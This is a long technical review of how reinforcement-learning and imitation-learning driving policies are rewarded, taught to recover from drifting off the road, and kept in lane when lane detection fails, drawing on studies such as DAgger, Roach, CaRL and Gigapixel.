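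With the alignment reward in place, cars left the track less often and completed more laps as the penalty increased from −1 to −50. At −100, more than half the drives ran out of time. This looks like the beginner's problem of standing still, although the cars may instead have driven slowly or gone the wrong way. Cars that left the track averaged 48 km/h at −100, compared with 127 km/h at −50.

At a penalty of −100, results varied widely between seeds. The mean number of completed laps per seed was 13 out of 50, with a standard deviation of 21.68. The only five whole numbers that fit those figures are 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0, so the agent completed every lap with one seed and none with three. It could still learn to drive well under the heavy penalty, but did so much less reliably. One possible explanation is that an agent that happens to learn steering early gets past the point where driving scores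 worse than staying put, while the others never do.

The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 26% success rate runs from 21% to 32%. This is far too narrow to predict how another seed would perform, because it treats the 250 drives as independent when the result depended mainly on the seed. The weight of −50 also doesn't carry over directly to another simulator, because it multiplies a penalty built into the game, and the game may increase that penalty further when it ends an episode.

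### One reward for progress

Jaeger and colleagues trace the idea of rewarding progress and ending the run at a mistake to *Learning to Drive in a Day*, a 2019 paper by Kendall and colleagues. Early work dealt with simple tasks, such as keeping to a lane on an empty street, where it was enough to reward forward speed and end the run at an infraction. When researchers added traffic, they found that agents trained this way learned too little, so they added more hints to the reward.

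Roach, a widely used agent for CARLA, has a reward of this second type. It adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading, each comparing the car with a desired value computed by hand-written rules. Its episodes also end if the car gets 3.5 m (one lane width on the example road) away from the lane the route planner chose. This rule keeps the car near its route but also prevents the agent from picking another lane to suit the traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach often hit other vehicles when it changed lanes where the planner told it to.

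They trained agents with both rewards using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that updates the network from small groups of recorded steps, called mini-batches. Larger mini-batches give smoother updates and make it easier to spread training over many machines. The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The figures after ± are standard deviations across five training runs.

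| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The hints in the Roach reward helped when mini-batches were small. With large mini-batches, the agent got stuck standing still on many routes, where it earned good rewards for position and heading and missed only the reward for speed. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the smoother updates from large mini-batches make it harder to escape such a local optimum, a behaviour that scores better than similar behaviours but worse than proper driving.

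The simple reward then allowed much longer training. An agent trained for 10 million steps with mini-batches of 1,024 scored 31 and completed 63% of the route. Training for 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384 raised the score to 64 and route completion to 82%, and took a week on one computer with eight graphics processors. Because the number of steps and the batch size changed together, the result does not show how much each contributed. A planner built from hand-written rules scored 73, although it had information about the test scenarios that the learned agent lacked.

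These results support rewarding one outcome instead of adding up many separate reward terms. They are weaker evidence about the off-road rule, because the two rewards differ in many ways and both can end an episode when the car strays. The agents also received a correct overhead map showing the road and lane markings, so they never had to work out from a camera where the road ended.

### Checking a reward before training

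Several of these faults are visible in the reward formula before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight sanity checks for finding such faults and applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving.

One check is for reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for behaviour the designer thinks will help, rather than for the outcome. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. One example is rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre. Staying near the centre usually goes with staying on the road, but rewarding it also penalises a car that moves over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting both. They also point to forms of shaping that are proven not to change which policies are best.

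Another check on a reward function is whether it ranks drives as people would. On a 1 km route in the standard MetaDrive environment, ignoring discounting and the speed bonus, a car that drives 500 m and then leaves the road scores about 495, while a car that never starts scores 0. The reward function therefore ranks the first car higher, although most people would rather keep a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end off the road.

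The same example fails a check on risk. Knox and colleagues propose finding the level of risk at which a gamble and a safe option score equally under the reward, and comparing it with the level that people accept. In this example no such level exists, because setting off scores higher than staying parked even if the car is certain to leave the road at the halfway point. The penalty would have to be above 500 for staying parked to score higher than that certain exit, and with a penalty that large, the beginner in the earlier table would also score higher by staying parked. So a reward that teaches an agent to drive may be unsuitable for deciding whether the finished agent is safe enough to use.

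Another check is whether the reward function encourages an undesirable habit of the trained agent. Roach's reward function, for example, rewards the car for standing at a red light, so early in training Jaeger and colleagues saw the agent wait at green lights for the next red. Driving off the road to stop accumulating negative reward would exploit the same type of loophole.

The remaining relevant checks give warnings rather than proof of a fault. One is for several terms that measure the same thing. In Khanzada and Kwon's simulator, a car that leaves the road can be penalised for being off the road, for its distance from the path, for its heading and for crossing a lane line, which makes the total penalty for an exit hard to see. Knox and colleagues also warn against adjusting the true reward by trial and error until the agent performs well, because the changes can have effects that nobody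 has examined. The racing study tuned its weights this way. Knox and colleagues also ask authors to state the discount factor, the step length and the termination rules, because without them nobody can work out how much an exit lowers the agent's total reward.

### What the agent learns beyond the edge

An agent learns from the states it visits. If the episode ends as soon as the car leaves the road, the agent gets plenty of practice near the edge, where a mistake loses all later reward in the episode, but none at driving off the road. Its network will still produce a steering command there, but the agent has never been rewarded or penalised for acting on one.

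With Khanzada and Kwon's one-second limit, the agent can make up to 20 decisions outside the road each time it leaves. A thousand exits during training would give up to 20,000 such decisions, compared with none under immediate termination. The agent gets fewer of them as it improves, because it leaves the road less often. PPO makes this worse because it discards its recorded steps after a few updates. Khanzada and Kwon's agents also learn from stored drives, so early excursions can remain useful for longer.

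There are still good reasons to end the episode when the car leaves the road. Doing so strongly deters the agent without a carefully chosen penalty, provided that staying on the road earns a positive reward. Jaeger and colleagues argue that breaking any hard limit should end the episode, because the agent then cannot reach the best score. Ending the episode also keeps a car that has spun into a field from filling the training data with useless steps. Practice on simulated grass may also mislead the agent, which could learn to cut corners across a verge where mud would trap a real car.

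Ending episodes early also has practical drawbacks. Resetting the standard CARLA benchmark software can take up to 60 seconds, according to Jaeger and colleagues, who had to modify it for training. An untrained model that left the road every few seconds would spend most of its time waiting for resets. MetaDrive has a version for safety research in which episodes continue after a crash with a vehicle or an object because, according to its documentation, very frequent termination makes training too hard to complete. The same reasoning applies to a model that keeps driving onto the grass.

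The main argument for continuing is that nobody resets a real car when it leaves the road. If the episode goes on, the agent can discover that steering back restores its income. The reward has to make this worthwhile, however. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step on the road, pays a fixed cost per step while it is outside, and could instead end the episode at no further cost. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps a second, returning is the better choice only if it takes less than a certain time:

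| Cost per step off the road | Longest return that still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.9 s |
| 1 | 3.4 s |
| 5 | 0.9 s |

A high penalty per step is meant to bring the car back quickly, but it can also make a slow, careful return score lower than giving up. A designer could avoid this by reducing the penalty per step or by penalising every way of giving up more heavily.

Starting some episodes off the road lets the agent practise recovering without first making a mistake. These episodes need a grace period, or they would end on the first step. Khanzada and Kwon suspend their lane rules for 1.0 s after each reset, which would allow such starts, although one second is short for getting back from deep grass. Offline training can use constructed examples instead. Selim and colleagues moved the car away from its recorded position and had it rejoin the original path after 2.0 s. They made 12,108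 such transitions, about 1.6% of their data, and kept the strict 0.5 m limit. Training can therefore combine a hard limit with recovery practice, as long as the practice begins inside the limit. Self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars, also produces unusual states.

It is still uncertain how much immediate termination reduces an agent's ability to recover. A direct test would train the same agent twice, once with immediate termination and once with a grace period, and then start both versions on the grass. Khanzada and Kwon used one termination rule for all their agents, and Jaeger and colleagues changed the whole reward at once, so neither comparison isolates the effect of immediate termination. A policy may recover even without off-road training. Kieto's cloned policy sometimes steered back, though it had the simulator's lane points to follow. Still, a designer who wants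 the car to recover has more reason to end the episode where a safe return becomes impossible, at the boundary of the recoverable set, than at the painted line.

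## How recovery is taught in training

To learn to return to the lane, a policy needs examples of a car out of position, each paired with a suitable action. Careful drivers produce few of these examples, so engineers have to create them. The oldest methods make the car appear slightly off centre, while recent ones let a simulated car drift to the edge of the road by itself.

### Shifted cameras and disturbed drivers

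Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, recognised early that a network needs examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake, as well as of accurate driving (quoted in Li, Wolinski and Lin, *ADAPS*, 2019). Swerving on purpose to record these recoveries puts other people at risk, and a network trained on the whole recording also learns to swerve. Pomerleau instead shifted and rotated the camera images in software to show the road as it would appear from a car further to one side or pointing at an angle. He then gave each altered image a steering label that would bring such a car back.

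PilotNet, a steering network that NVIDIA published in 2016, used extra cameras for the same purpose. Li and colleagues copied the arrangement, mounting three forward-facing cameras behind the windscreen. They labelled the centre camera's images with the actual steering angle and the side cameras' images with adjusted angles. After training, the policy needed only the centre camera.

If the left camera sits 0.5 m from the middle of the example car, its image is roughly what the centre camera would record with the car 0.5 m too far left, so the label should be a turn to the right. Returning to the lane centre in two seconds requires turning the front wheels by about 0.06 degrees at 25 m/s, or 0.6 degrees at 8 m/s. The label therefore depends on the car's speed and on the return time the designer chooses. At motorway speed the label must also be precise, because a constant error of a tenth of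 a degree takes the example car to the line in 2.1 seconds.

Even a camera on the side of the car would be only 0.9 m from the middle, giving the same view as from a car whose side is 5 cm over the lane line. Software can shift an image further, but it cannot recover what a hedge or a parked van hid from the original camera. The car also never drives from the displaced position, so the data contain a first steering action but not the car's response to it.

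DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, adds random noise to the expert's controls during recording. The noise makes the car wander, and the expert steers it back. The policy learns from the steering the expert intended rather than from the noisy command. The recordings then cover a region around the expert's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, under this condition, errors grow only in proportion to the length of the drive.

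The size of the noise limits how far the car strays. If a disturbance turns the example car's front wheels by half a degree for half a second, the car ends up 0.24 m off centre with a heading error of 2.2 degrees. The expert then has about 0.6 seconds to correct the car before it reaches the line. Engineers could accept that margin in a simulator or on a test track, but hardly on a public road.

Yadav and colleagues group DART with ChauffeurNet, a 2018 system that trains on recordings in which the car's position has been altered. They object that such changes can create states no real car could reach. This objection applies more strongly to altering positions than to adding noise to the controls, because a car given noisy commands still moves as its tyres and steering allow.

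### Letting the learner make the mistakes

With noise, an engineer decides how the car goes wrong. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, uses the policy's own mistakes. In Ross and colleagues' basic version, the loop has five steps:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers record each observation with the expert's action.
2. They train a policy to copy those actions.
3. The policy drives. For every observation it receives, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken, but the car follows the policy.
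4. The engineers add these new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the first policy runs wide on a left-hand bend, the second round of data contains images from the outside of that bend, labelled with steering to the left. The next policy may make a different mistake, which the following round covers. The training set keeps the old examples, so each new policy is still trained on normal driving. The engineers can also let the expert do some of the driving in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations that later policies never reach. The method is meant to reduce the compounding errors behind the quadratic bound.

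Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the policy only had to steer, five times a second. It calculated the steering from a weighted sum of the colour values in an image of 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Each iteration added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 data points, and the researchers measured success by the average number of falls off the track per lap.

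A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five iterations and never fell off after 15, when the training set held about 15,000 labelled images.

SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, still averaged about two falls per lap after 20 iterations. It also trains a new policy in each round, but it keeps the old ones and picks among them at random for every steering decision. With the settings in this test, the final mixture used its first policy, which had learned only from the expert's driving, for about 11% of decisions. Ross and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the random choice of policy.

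After each fall, the game put the kart back at the centre of the track, so the training data included the approach to a fall but no driving back onto the track. DAgger taught the kart to correct its course before it reached the edge, but the experiment did not test whether the kart could return after going over it.

In a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., the game continued when Mario got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that had learned only from the expert had no examples of jumping from right beside one and often got stuck. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labelled those frames, and later policies learned to get free. A driving simulator could also let a car continue on the grass, as long as the expert knew what to do there.

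The Mario experiment also points to a drawback of continuing. A character that stays stuck produces many nearly identical frames, as would a car stuck in a ditch. When the expert took half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, Mario travelled slightly further on average than when the expert took none after the first round (3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long). Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's actions freed Mario and so produced more varied data.

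DAgger is hard to use with a real car. Yadav and colleagues note that relying on people to label actions limits its scale, and Li and colleagues point out that each iteration may involve an accident. Li and colleagues' system, ADAPS, uses simulated accidents instead. The policy drives a car in a 3D simulator until it hits something, and a collision-avoidance program then analyses the accident in a 2D simulator. The program finds when it would first have detected the danger and the last moment when it could still have avoided the collision, and computes many safe paths the car could have taken. The system then places the simulated car along these paths and records images with the corresponding steering.

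So a single accident can produce far more recovery examples than another run of the policy. The last moment at which the accident can be avoided is also a practical estimate of where the recoverable set ends, at least for that program. ADAPS deals with collisions rather than road departures, but the same search could look for the last moment at which a car can still stay on the road.

### Using the recorded path as the label

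A newer group of methods teaches recovery without an expert to correct the car during training. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav and colleagues start from a recorded position and have the network plan six seconds ahead. They move the car along the first two seconds of that plan, have the network plan again from there, and repeat this after two more seconds. They train the network by comparing each plan with what the recorded driver did during the remaining time. If the car has drifted left, the recorded path lies to its right, and the network learns to steer back towards it.

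The network cannot improve its score by changing the earlier plan. Without this restriction, training could adjust the first two seconds so that the car ended up somewhere easier to plan from, instead of improving the network's response to the drift. Yadav and colleagues trained networks both ways. Those trained without the restriction had their lowest collision rate at exactly the replanning interval used in training, while those trained with it also did well when they planned more often.

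The network proposes several paths, but the car can follow only one, so Yadav and colleagues correct only the proposal that caused the drift. On nuScenes, with a new plan every half second, the error in the most probable path's final position rose from 7.88 m to 12.51 m when they let the choice of proposal change at each new plan during training. The off-road rate also rose, from 1.86% to 2.47%, but this increase is uncertain because the results varied so much between training runs.

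The recorded path can be an unrealistic label for a car that has drifted too far. On nuScenes, the first target point is half a second ahead. If the car is 1 m to the left of the recorded path and moving parallel to it, reaching that point would take a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry tarmac. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that rejoining the path might sometimes be impossible. They expected this to cause abrupt corrections or training that failed to settle, but saw neither. However, each rollout starts from a recorded position and makes its last plan after four seconds, which limits how far the car can drift.

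In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) construct a training label for a car that has drifted. They find the two recorded positions nearest to the car, blend the paths that the human driver took from them, and choose the closest match to the blended path from a set of 4,096 standard paths. The policy learns partly by copying this path and partly through reinforcement learning on a fixed set of simulated drives.

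Those drives came from existing policies with noise added to their planned paths, and many ended in crashes. A policy that copied the actions in the drives completed only 16.0% of the route on average in ordinary scenes. The main version with constructed labels completed 52.8%, but 51.1% of its episodes in those scenes still ended in a collision, counting collisions with road boundaries.

### Views from places the camera never went

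Camera-based policies need an image for each displaced position. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gets these images from reconstructed street scenes. The reconstruction technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a recorded scene as many small, soft-edged coloured shapes. A computer can then draw the scene from viewpoints the original camera never occupied.

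Lin and colleagues start with a policy that has already learned from human driving. They rotate its planned paths by several degrees, change their length and add noise, then simulate the resulting drives and discard those that go too far from the recording or score too poorly. They train two more networks on the remaining data. One, the adapter, proposes corrections to the original policy's path. The other estimates the reward each candidate path would earn over the next 1.25 seconds, based on progress, distance from the route, collisions and speed. While driving, the adapter proposes 20 candidates and the car follows the one with the highest estimate.

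Lin and colleagues trained on scenes from Singapore and tested in the simulator on 70 scenes from Boston. When the original policy was UniAD, an existing end-to-end network, average route completion rose from 39.3% to 93.7%, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 74.0 to 92.9 out of 100.

Most of this improvement seems to come from choosing well among candidate paths. With the reward estimates but without the adapter, the drivable-area score was 94.1. When Lin and colleagues also removed the estimate of distance from the route, the score fell to 81.0. The adapter helped more in scenes where another vehicle created a hazard, but there were only ten such scenes.

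The drivable-area score is also more lenient than it sounds. HUGSIM, the simulator that Lin and colleagues used for both training and testing, gives the full score if more than half of the car's area is on the ground surface in the reconstruction. The example car could get the full score while driving parallel to the road with almost 0.9 m of its width outside, even though it would already be in an off-road state.

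Image quality limits how far the car can move from the recorded path. Lin and colleagues compared rendered images with real ones and found that the match worsened as the car moved sideways. They judged the images sufficiently realistic up to about 0.6 m. If the original driver was at the lane centre, the example car's nearest wheel would still be 0.25 m from the line at that distance, so the images stop being dependable before the car starts to leave the lane. Beyond 0.6 m, a policy may learn to respond to rendering flaws that a real camera would never produce.

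### Self-play at scale

A simulator that generates its world from scratch doesn't have to keep the car close to a recorded path. Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025, trains a driving policy through self-play, with copies of the policy driving among each other. As the policy improves, the copies create situations for each other that recordings of human driving rarely contain. Rowe and colleagues describe Gigaflow as running hundreds of thousands of simulation steps a second, which is possible partly because the policy receives lists of nearby vehicles and road segments instead of images.

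Rowe and colleagues extended this approach to cameras in June 2026 with a simulator called Gigapixel. It draws scenes from plain boxes and strips, and runs at about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. Learning to drive from these images by trial and error would still have taken too long, so they first trained a small teacher policy in their own version of Gigaflow. The teacher received exact positions and practised for 25 billion steps, or about 240 years of driving, in 24 hours on eight processors.

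The teacher then served as the expert in a version of DAgger. A camera-based student drove every vehicle in the scene, so every vehicle supplied training examples. At the states the student reached, the simulator copied the scene, the teacher drove in the copy for four seconds, and the teacher's path became the student's label, with no human labeling. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 1/3,000 as many steps as reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score.

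After adapting the student to real camera images, Rowe and colleagues tested it in HUGSIM. The score below multiplies route completion by a measure of safe and comfortable driving. That measure drops to zero in any step with a collision or an off-road violation. DrivoR is a planner that scores several candidate paths, and the single-path version produces only one.

| Planner and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
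|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| DrivoR, Gigapixel | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |
| Single-path DrivoR, human driving | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Single-path DrivoR, Gigapixel | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

Gigapixel training raised both averages, mainly through the Medium scenes. The imitation-trained DrivoR still did better on Extreme scenes, scoring 32.5 against the Gigapixel version's 21.6, and on Easy scenes, although Rowe and colleagues' text mentions only the Extreme exception. In Extreme scenes, other vehicles try hardest to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained planner tended to drive fast and sometimes outran these vehicles, while the Gigapixel planner gave way and often got stuck. Across all the tests, the imitation-trained planner's average collision speed was 5.27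 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the Gigapixel planner. The Gigapixel planner's lower Extreme score therefore partly reflects more cautious driving.

HUGSIM's levels differ in how aggressively the other vehicles behave, so they barely test whether a car can return to its lane. The second stage of the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark is more relevant because it starts the car away from the recorded path. On this test, Gigapixel training raised DrivoR's drivable-area score from 88.4 to 92.9, and the single-path version's from 68.5 to 77.4. But DrivoR also reached 91.6 when it learned from human driving plus SimScale, a set of simulated recovery examples. Much of the benefit may come from having displaced states in the training data, whichever method produces them.

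A comparison within Gigapixel supports this. Rowe and colleagues trained the single-path planner in three ways and tested each version in HUGSIM. Plain behaviour cloning scored 18.6 on average, DAgger with one vehicle under the student's control scored 30.1, and self-play DAgger scored 33.2. Most of the gain came from labelling the states that the student itself reached, and the rest came from self-play.

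Rowe and colleagues also show one recovery in detail. The car starts near the road boundary and must turn slowly and carefully to stay on the road. The Gigapixel planner slows down and steers back to a normal lane position, while the imitation-trained planner steers too little and drifts off the road. This is a single example that they chose, but it fits the NAVSIM-v2 scores. Because the car starts inside the boundary, the example shows the planner preventing a road departure rather than returning from the verge.

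### Where the examples stop

Most of these methods provide practice up to the edge of the road but little or none beyond it.

| Method | Off-course states in the training data | What happens beyond the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera views | Small changes in position and heading | The car never drives there |
| DART | Deviations that the expert can correct | Covered only if the noise takes the car there |
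| DAgger in the kart game | States the learner reaches before a fall | The game returns the kart to the centre |
| *Rectify, Don't Regret* | Up to four seconds of the network's own drift | Training continues, with the recorded path as the target |
| Constructed expert labels | Drift by noisy or random policies | The episode ends with a penalty |
| Model-Based Policy Adaptation | Altered paths close to a recorded drive | The reward estimator learns from these cases, but the adapter does not |
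| Gigapixel | States reached in self-play, including near the road edge | The car stops, and the student receives no labels from it |

*Rectify, Don't Regret* is the exception, because it has no rule that ends a rollout at the road edge. A network that drifts onto the verge still learns to aim for the recorded path. But it only trains on verges it reaches within four seconds, and the simulated car follows its planned path exactly, whatever the surface.

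Gigapixel also leaves out some states in which the car is still on the road. Rowe and colleagues discard any four-second teacher path that includes a collision or leaves the road, because copying a bad path would do harm. If a car is so close to the edge, or so fast, that even the teacher cannot keep it on the road, the student gets no example for that state. The student therefore never learns to leave the road as safely as possible, for instance by braking in a straight line instead of swerving.

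The problem is harder in a ditch, where no suitable steering label may exist. A blend of two recorded paths could lead through the bank, and an expert could only advise the car to stay still. Even when the teacher can find a way back, the student may be unable to detect it. Gigapixel's teacher receives the exact position of the road edge, while the student has to find it in an image. Rowe and colleagues warn that the student may lack the information to reproduce the teacher's choice when something blocks the view.

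Simulators would also need better models of the ground. Gigapixel uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as two wheels that roll in the direction they point, without sliding, on both tarmac and grass. Rowe and colleagues say their simulated world also leaves out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting.

The correct action can depend on the surface. Suppose the example car leaves the road at an angle of 10 degrees, moving sideways at about 4.3 m/s. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, as on dry tarmac, the driver can stop the outward movement within 1.2 m. If wet grass allows only 2.5 m/s², stopping it takes 3.8 m. If there is a ditch 2 m from the road, steering back works with the grip of dry tarmac, but on the wet grass the car reaches the ditch. A simulator that gives grass the grip of tarmac would assign the same steering label to both cases.

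## What the car can do when perception reports no lanes

When rain, worn paint or new tarmac leaves the software with no lane lines to follow, the car can steer by its last estimate of the lane for a second or two, but then it needs something else to follow.

### What a lane detector reports

A classical lane detector finds edges in the camera image, picks out those that could belong to a painted line and fits a curve to them. Michalke, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Where can I drive?*, describe detectors that fit a clothoid, a curve whose bend tightens or relaxes at a steady rate, and update it from frame to frame. Over a short distance, a simpler formula is close enough:

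y(x) = y₀ + θx + ½κx²

Here y is the line's sideways distance from the car at a distance x ahead. The detector estimates the line's current sideways distance (y₀), the angle in radians between the line and the car's heading (θ), and the line's curvature (κ), which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend.

The detector gives each line a confidence score. Engineers set a threshold, and "no lane" often means only that the score fell below it. Thresholds differ even between studies of the same system, the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls a confidence below 0.5 low, while *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls anything below 0.8 problematic. A line with a confidence of 0.7 would pass the first test and fail the second.

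Carmakers use different codes to indicate whether the car has detected a lane. Yang and colleagues decoded the lane signals of 13 production models. Honda's signal is a continuous probability, and Hyundai's is a level from 0 to 3, where 0 means the car has not detected the lane. Toyota and Lexus use 2 for "not detected".

### Four reasons for a missing lane

An empty lane output has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

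| Cause | Evidence for it | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|
| The road has no markings | The road edges are clear, other detections look normal, and the map shows an unmarked road | Continue at a suitable speed, using the road edges |
| The detector missed the markings | Lines were visible a moment ago or appear on the map, and there is rain, glare, worn paint or a vehicle covering them | Slow down and bridge the gap with another source |
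| The car is not on a road | The ride is rough, the wheels slip, or the car's estimated position is outside the road | Slow down without sharp steering and begin recovery |
| A sensor has failed | The image is black, frozen or blurred, or vehicles that the radar detects are missing from it | Stop relying on that sensor and prepare to hand over or stop |

The car can first check whether the camera still detects other objects. If it tracks the same vehicles as the radar, the camera is probably working, and the problem is more likely to be the markings or the lane software. Heavy rain makes this test less reliable because it can hide the paint and blur the windscreen at the same time.

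A map helps the car tell whether a road has no markings or perception has missed them, but a map from last month may show lines on a road that workers resurfaced last week. Markings can also end by design, as at some ramps and merges. Wang and colleagues found that some cars still locate the lane correctly there, while others lose it or mistake another line for its edge.

Misjudging why perception reports no lanes can be dangerous. If the car is on grass but the software treats the missing lanes as a brief detection failure, the car may hold its speed and steer along a lane it has already left. If the software treats an unmarked country road as a camera failure, the car may stop where the driver behind does not expect it to.

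### How long the last known lane lasts

Suppose the detector goes blank while the example car is centred in its lane at 25 m/s. The car can keep following the last curve that the detector fitted, but errors in that curve push it sideways:

sideways error = vθt + ½v²κt²

In this formula, v is the speed, t is the time since the detector stopped reporting lanes, θ is the error in the estimated heading and κ is the error in the estimated curvature. The table shows when the car would use up its 0.85 m margin.

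| Error in the last estimate | Time to the line | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Heading wrong by 1 degree | 1.9 s | 49 m |
| Bend of 500 m radius taken for a straight road | 1.2 s | 29 m |
| Both errors, pushing the same way | 0.9 s | 22 m |
| Bend of 400 m radius taken for one of 500 m | 2.3 s | 58 m |

At half the speed, the times double but the distances stay the same. Slowing down gives the detector more time to find the lane again and a person more time to respond, but it doesn't let the car travel further on the old estimate. A car that starts off centre, 0.4 m closer to the outer line on the 500 m bend, reaches that line in 0.85 seconds.

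Very short gaps in lane detection do little harm. In their tests, Michalke and colleagues counted steering as continuously available if the detector lost the lane for no more than five frames in a row, which is a third of a second at 15 frames a second. On the 500 m bend, the example car would drift only 7 cm in that time, even if it steered straight ahead.

Many losses last much longer. Yang and colleagues measured how long cars kept showing the driver that they had not detected the lane. The median for the one Honda model was 3 to 4 seconds, depending on the markings. For Hyundai models it was 5 seconds on clear markings and 14 seconds on faded ones. At 25 m/s, a car travels 350 m in 14 seconds. 63% of the Hyundai losses on faded markings were still continuing when the recording ended, so their true durations are longer. These recordings come from a collection of difficult driving, so such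 losses are probably less common on an ordinary trip.

### What can stand in for the lane

The simplest fallback is to follow a single remaining line. If the car can see the right-hand line and knows the lane is 3.5 m wide, it can aim for a point 1.75 m to the left of that line. Wang and colleagues recorded a Ford Mustang Mach-E that stayed centred where the road split, and they suspect it followed the line that did not change. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 m to the left at a merge before its lane keeping disengaged. Following one line fails when that line leads into an exit.

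A high-definition map includes bends that the camera cannot see. But if the car's estimate of its position across the road is wrong by 0.5 m, only 0.35 m of the example car's margin remains for steering errors. Roadworks can also make the map wrong. Michalke and colleagues therefore keep the map separate from the camera's lane detection until a late stage, so that map errors cannot affect what the camera detects.

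When the car can't detect lane markings, it can still use kerbs and barriers as a guide, and radar or LiDAR can detect these in the dark. Keeping a fixed distance from a barrier holds the car in its lane only while the barrier runs parallel to the lane. If the barrier veers away at 2 degrees, as it might at the start of an exit, a car following it reaches its lane line in about one second. Michalke and colleagues regard radar reflections from crash barriers as only weak evidence of the lane's borders. LiDAR can also detect paint by its reflectivity, but only over a limited range.

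When spray or snow hides the markings, the car can follow the vehicle ahead. The software should steer along the path that vehicle has taken, because aiming at its current position would cut the corner on a bend. This method requires a vehicle ahead that is going the same way, and it fails if that vehicle changes lane, takes an exit or drifts off the road.

Drivable-area detection, also called free-space detection, works on unmarked roads, but the area it detects includes the oncoming lane. On a two-lane road, a car that centres itself in that area has half its width on the wrong side.

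Michalke and colleagues dealt with this by training a small network to mark only the corridor belonging to the car's own lane, up to the vehicle ahead. They labelled about 5,000 images, recorded in conditions where the test car's classical detector had failed to support automatic steering. They compared the network with a classical detector on 17 recordings of 30 seconds each. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each method produced a usable corridor.

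| Condition | Recordings | Classical detector | Corridor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun after rain | 2 | 21% | 95% |
| Heavy rain | 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Faded lines | 6 | 44% | 75% |
| Direct sunlight | 3 | 82% | 72% |

In the remaining three recordings, both methods were usable in at least 97% of frames. The network did worse in direct sunlight, which its training images did not include. Where the lines were faded, the network gave a corridor without a long gap in four of the six recordings, while the classical detector did so in none.

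These figures measure availability rather than accuracy. A corridor counted as usable if it was between 2 m and 6 m wide and reached at least 0.7 seconds ahead, so one of the right width but a metre too far left would still count. In a separate test on about 500 labelled images, the overlap between the network's corridor and the correct one scored 97.6% on average, where 100% is a perfect match.

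An end-to-end policy can drive without explicit lane detection. Graves, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration*, tested such a policy on a small wheeled robot that followed lanes of tape on a carpet. One network learned to predict from camera images how far the robot would be from the lane's centre and how far it would be angled away from the lane's direction, over several time spans, if it kept driving the same way. A second network learned to choose the steering and speed from those predictions.

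The training data contained no damaged markings. On three test tracks with damaged tape, the robot was out of its lane 0%, 7.19% and 9.42% of the time, compared with 0%, 1.5% and 0% on the same tracks with intact tape. A different policy, which learned to steer directly from the images, was out of its lane 3.8% of the time in one direction and 54.2% in the other, even on intact tape. Removing the lane detector is therefore not enough to make a policy robust. The more successful policy still learned about lane position, using a map and a laser scanner that it needed only in training. The robot's target speed was 0.4 m/s, about a sixtieth of the example car's speed, so it had far more time to correct its mistakes.

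### How production cars cope with poor markings

On clear, gently curving roads, the production cars that Wang and colleagues studied stayed within about 0.2 m of the lane centre. The most common conditions in their recordings of failures were faded lines, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves. In one recording, a car on a pale road with white lines moved 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left as a large truck passed on its left, and the driver took over. A deviation of 0.8 m would leave the example car 5 cm from the line.

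Wang and colleagues selected these recordings because the car had strayed more than 0.25 m or its lane keeping had disengaged. The recordings therefore show which conditions occur in failures, but not how likely a car is to fail on a particular faded road. A car can also stray when its lane detection is good. An Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide on a sharp left-hand bend, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits on how strongly or quickly the system may turn the wheel.

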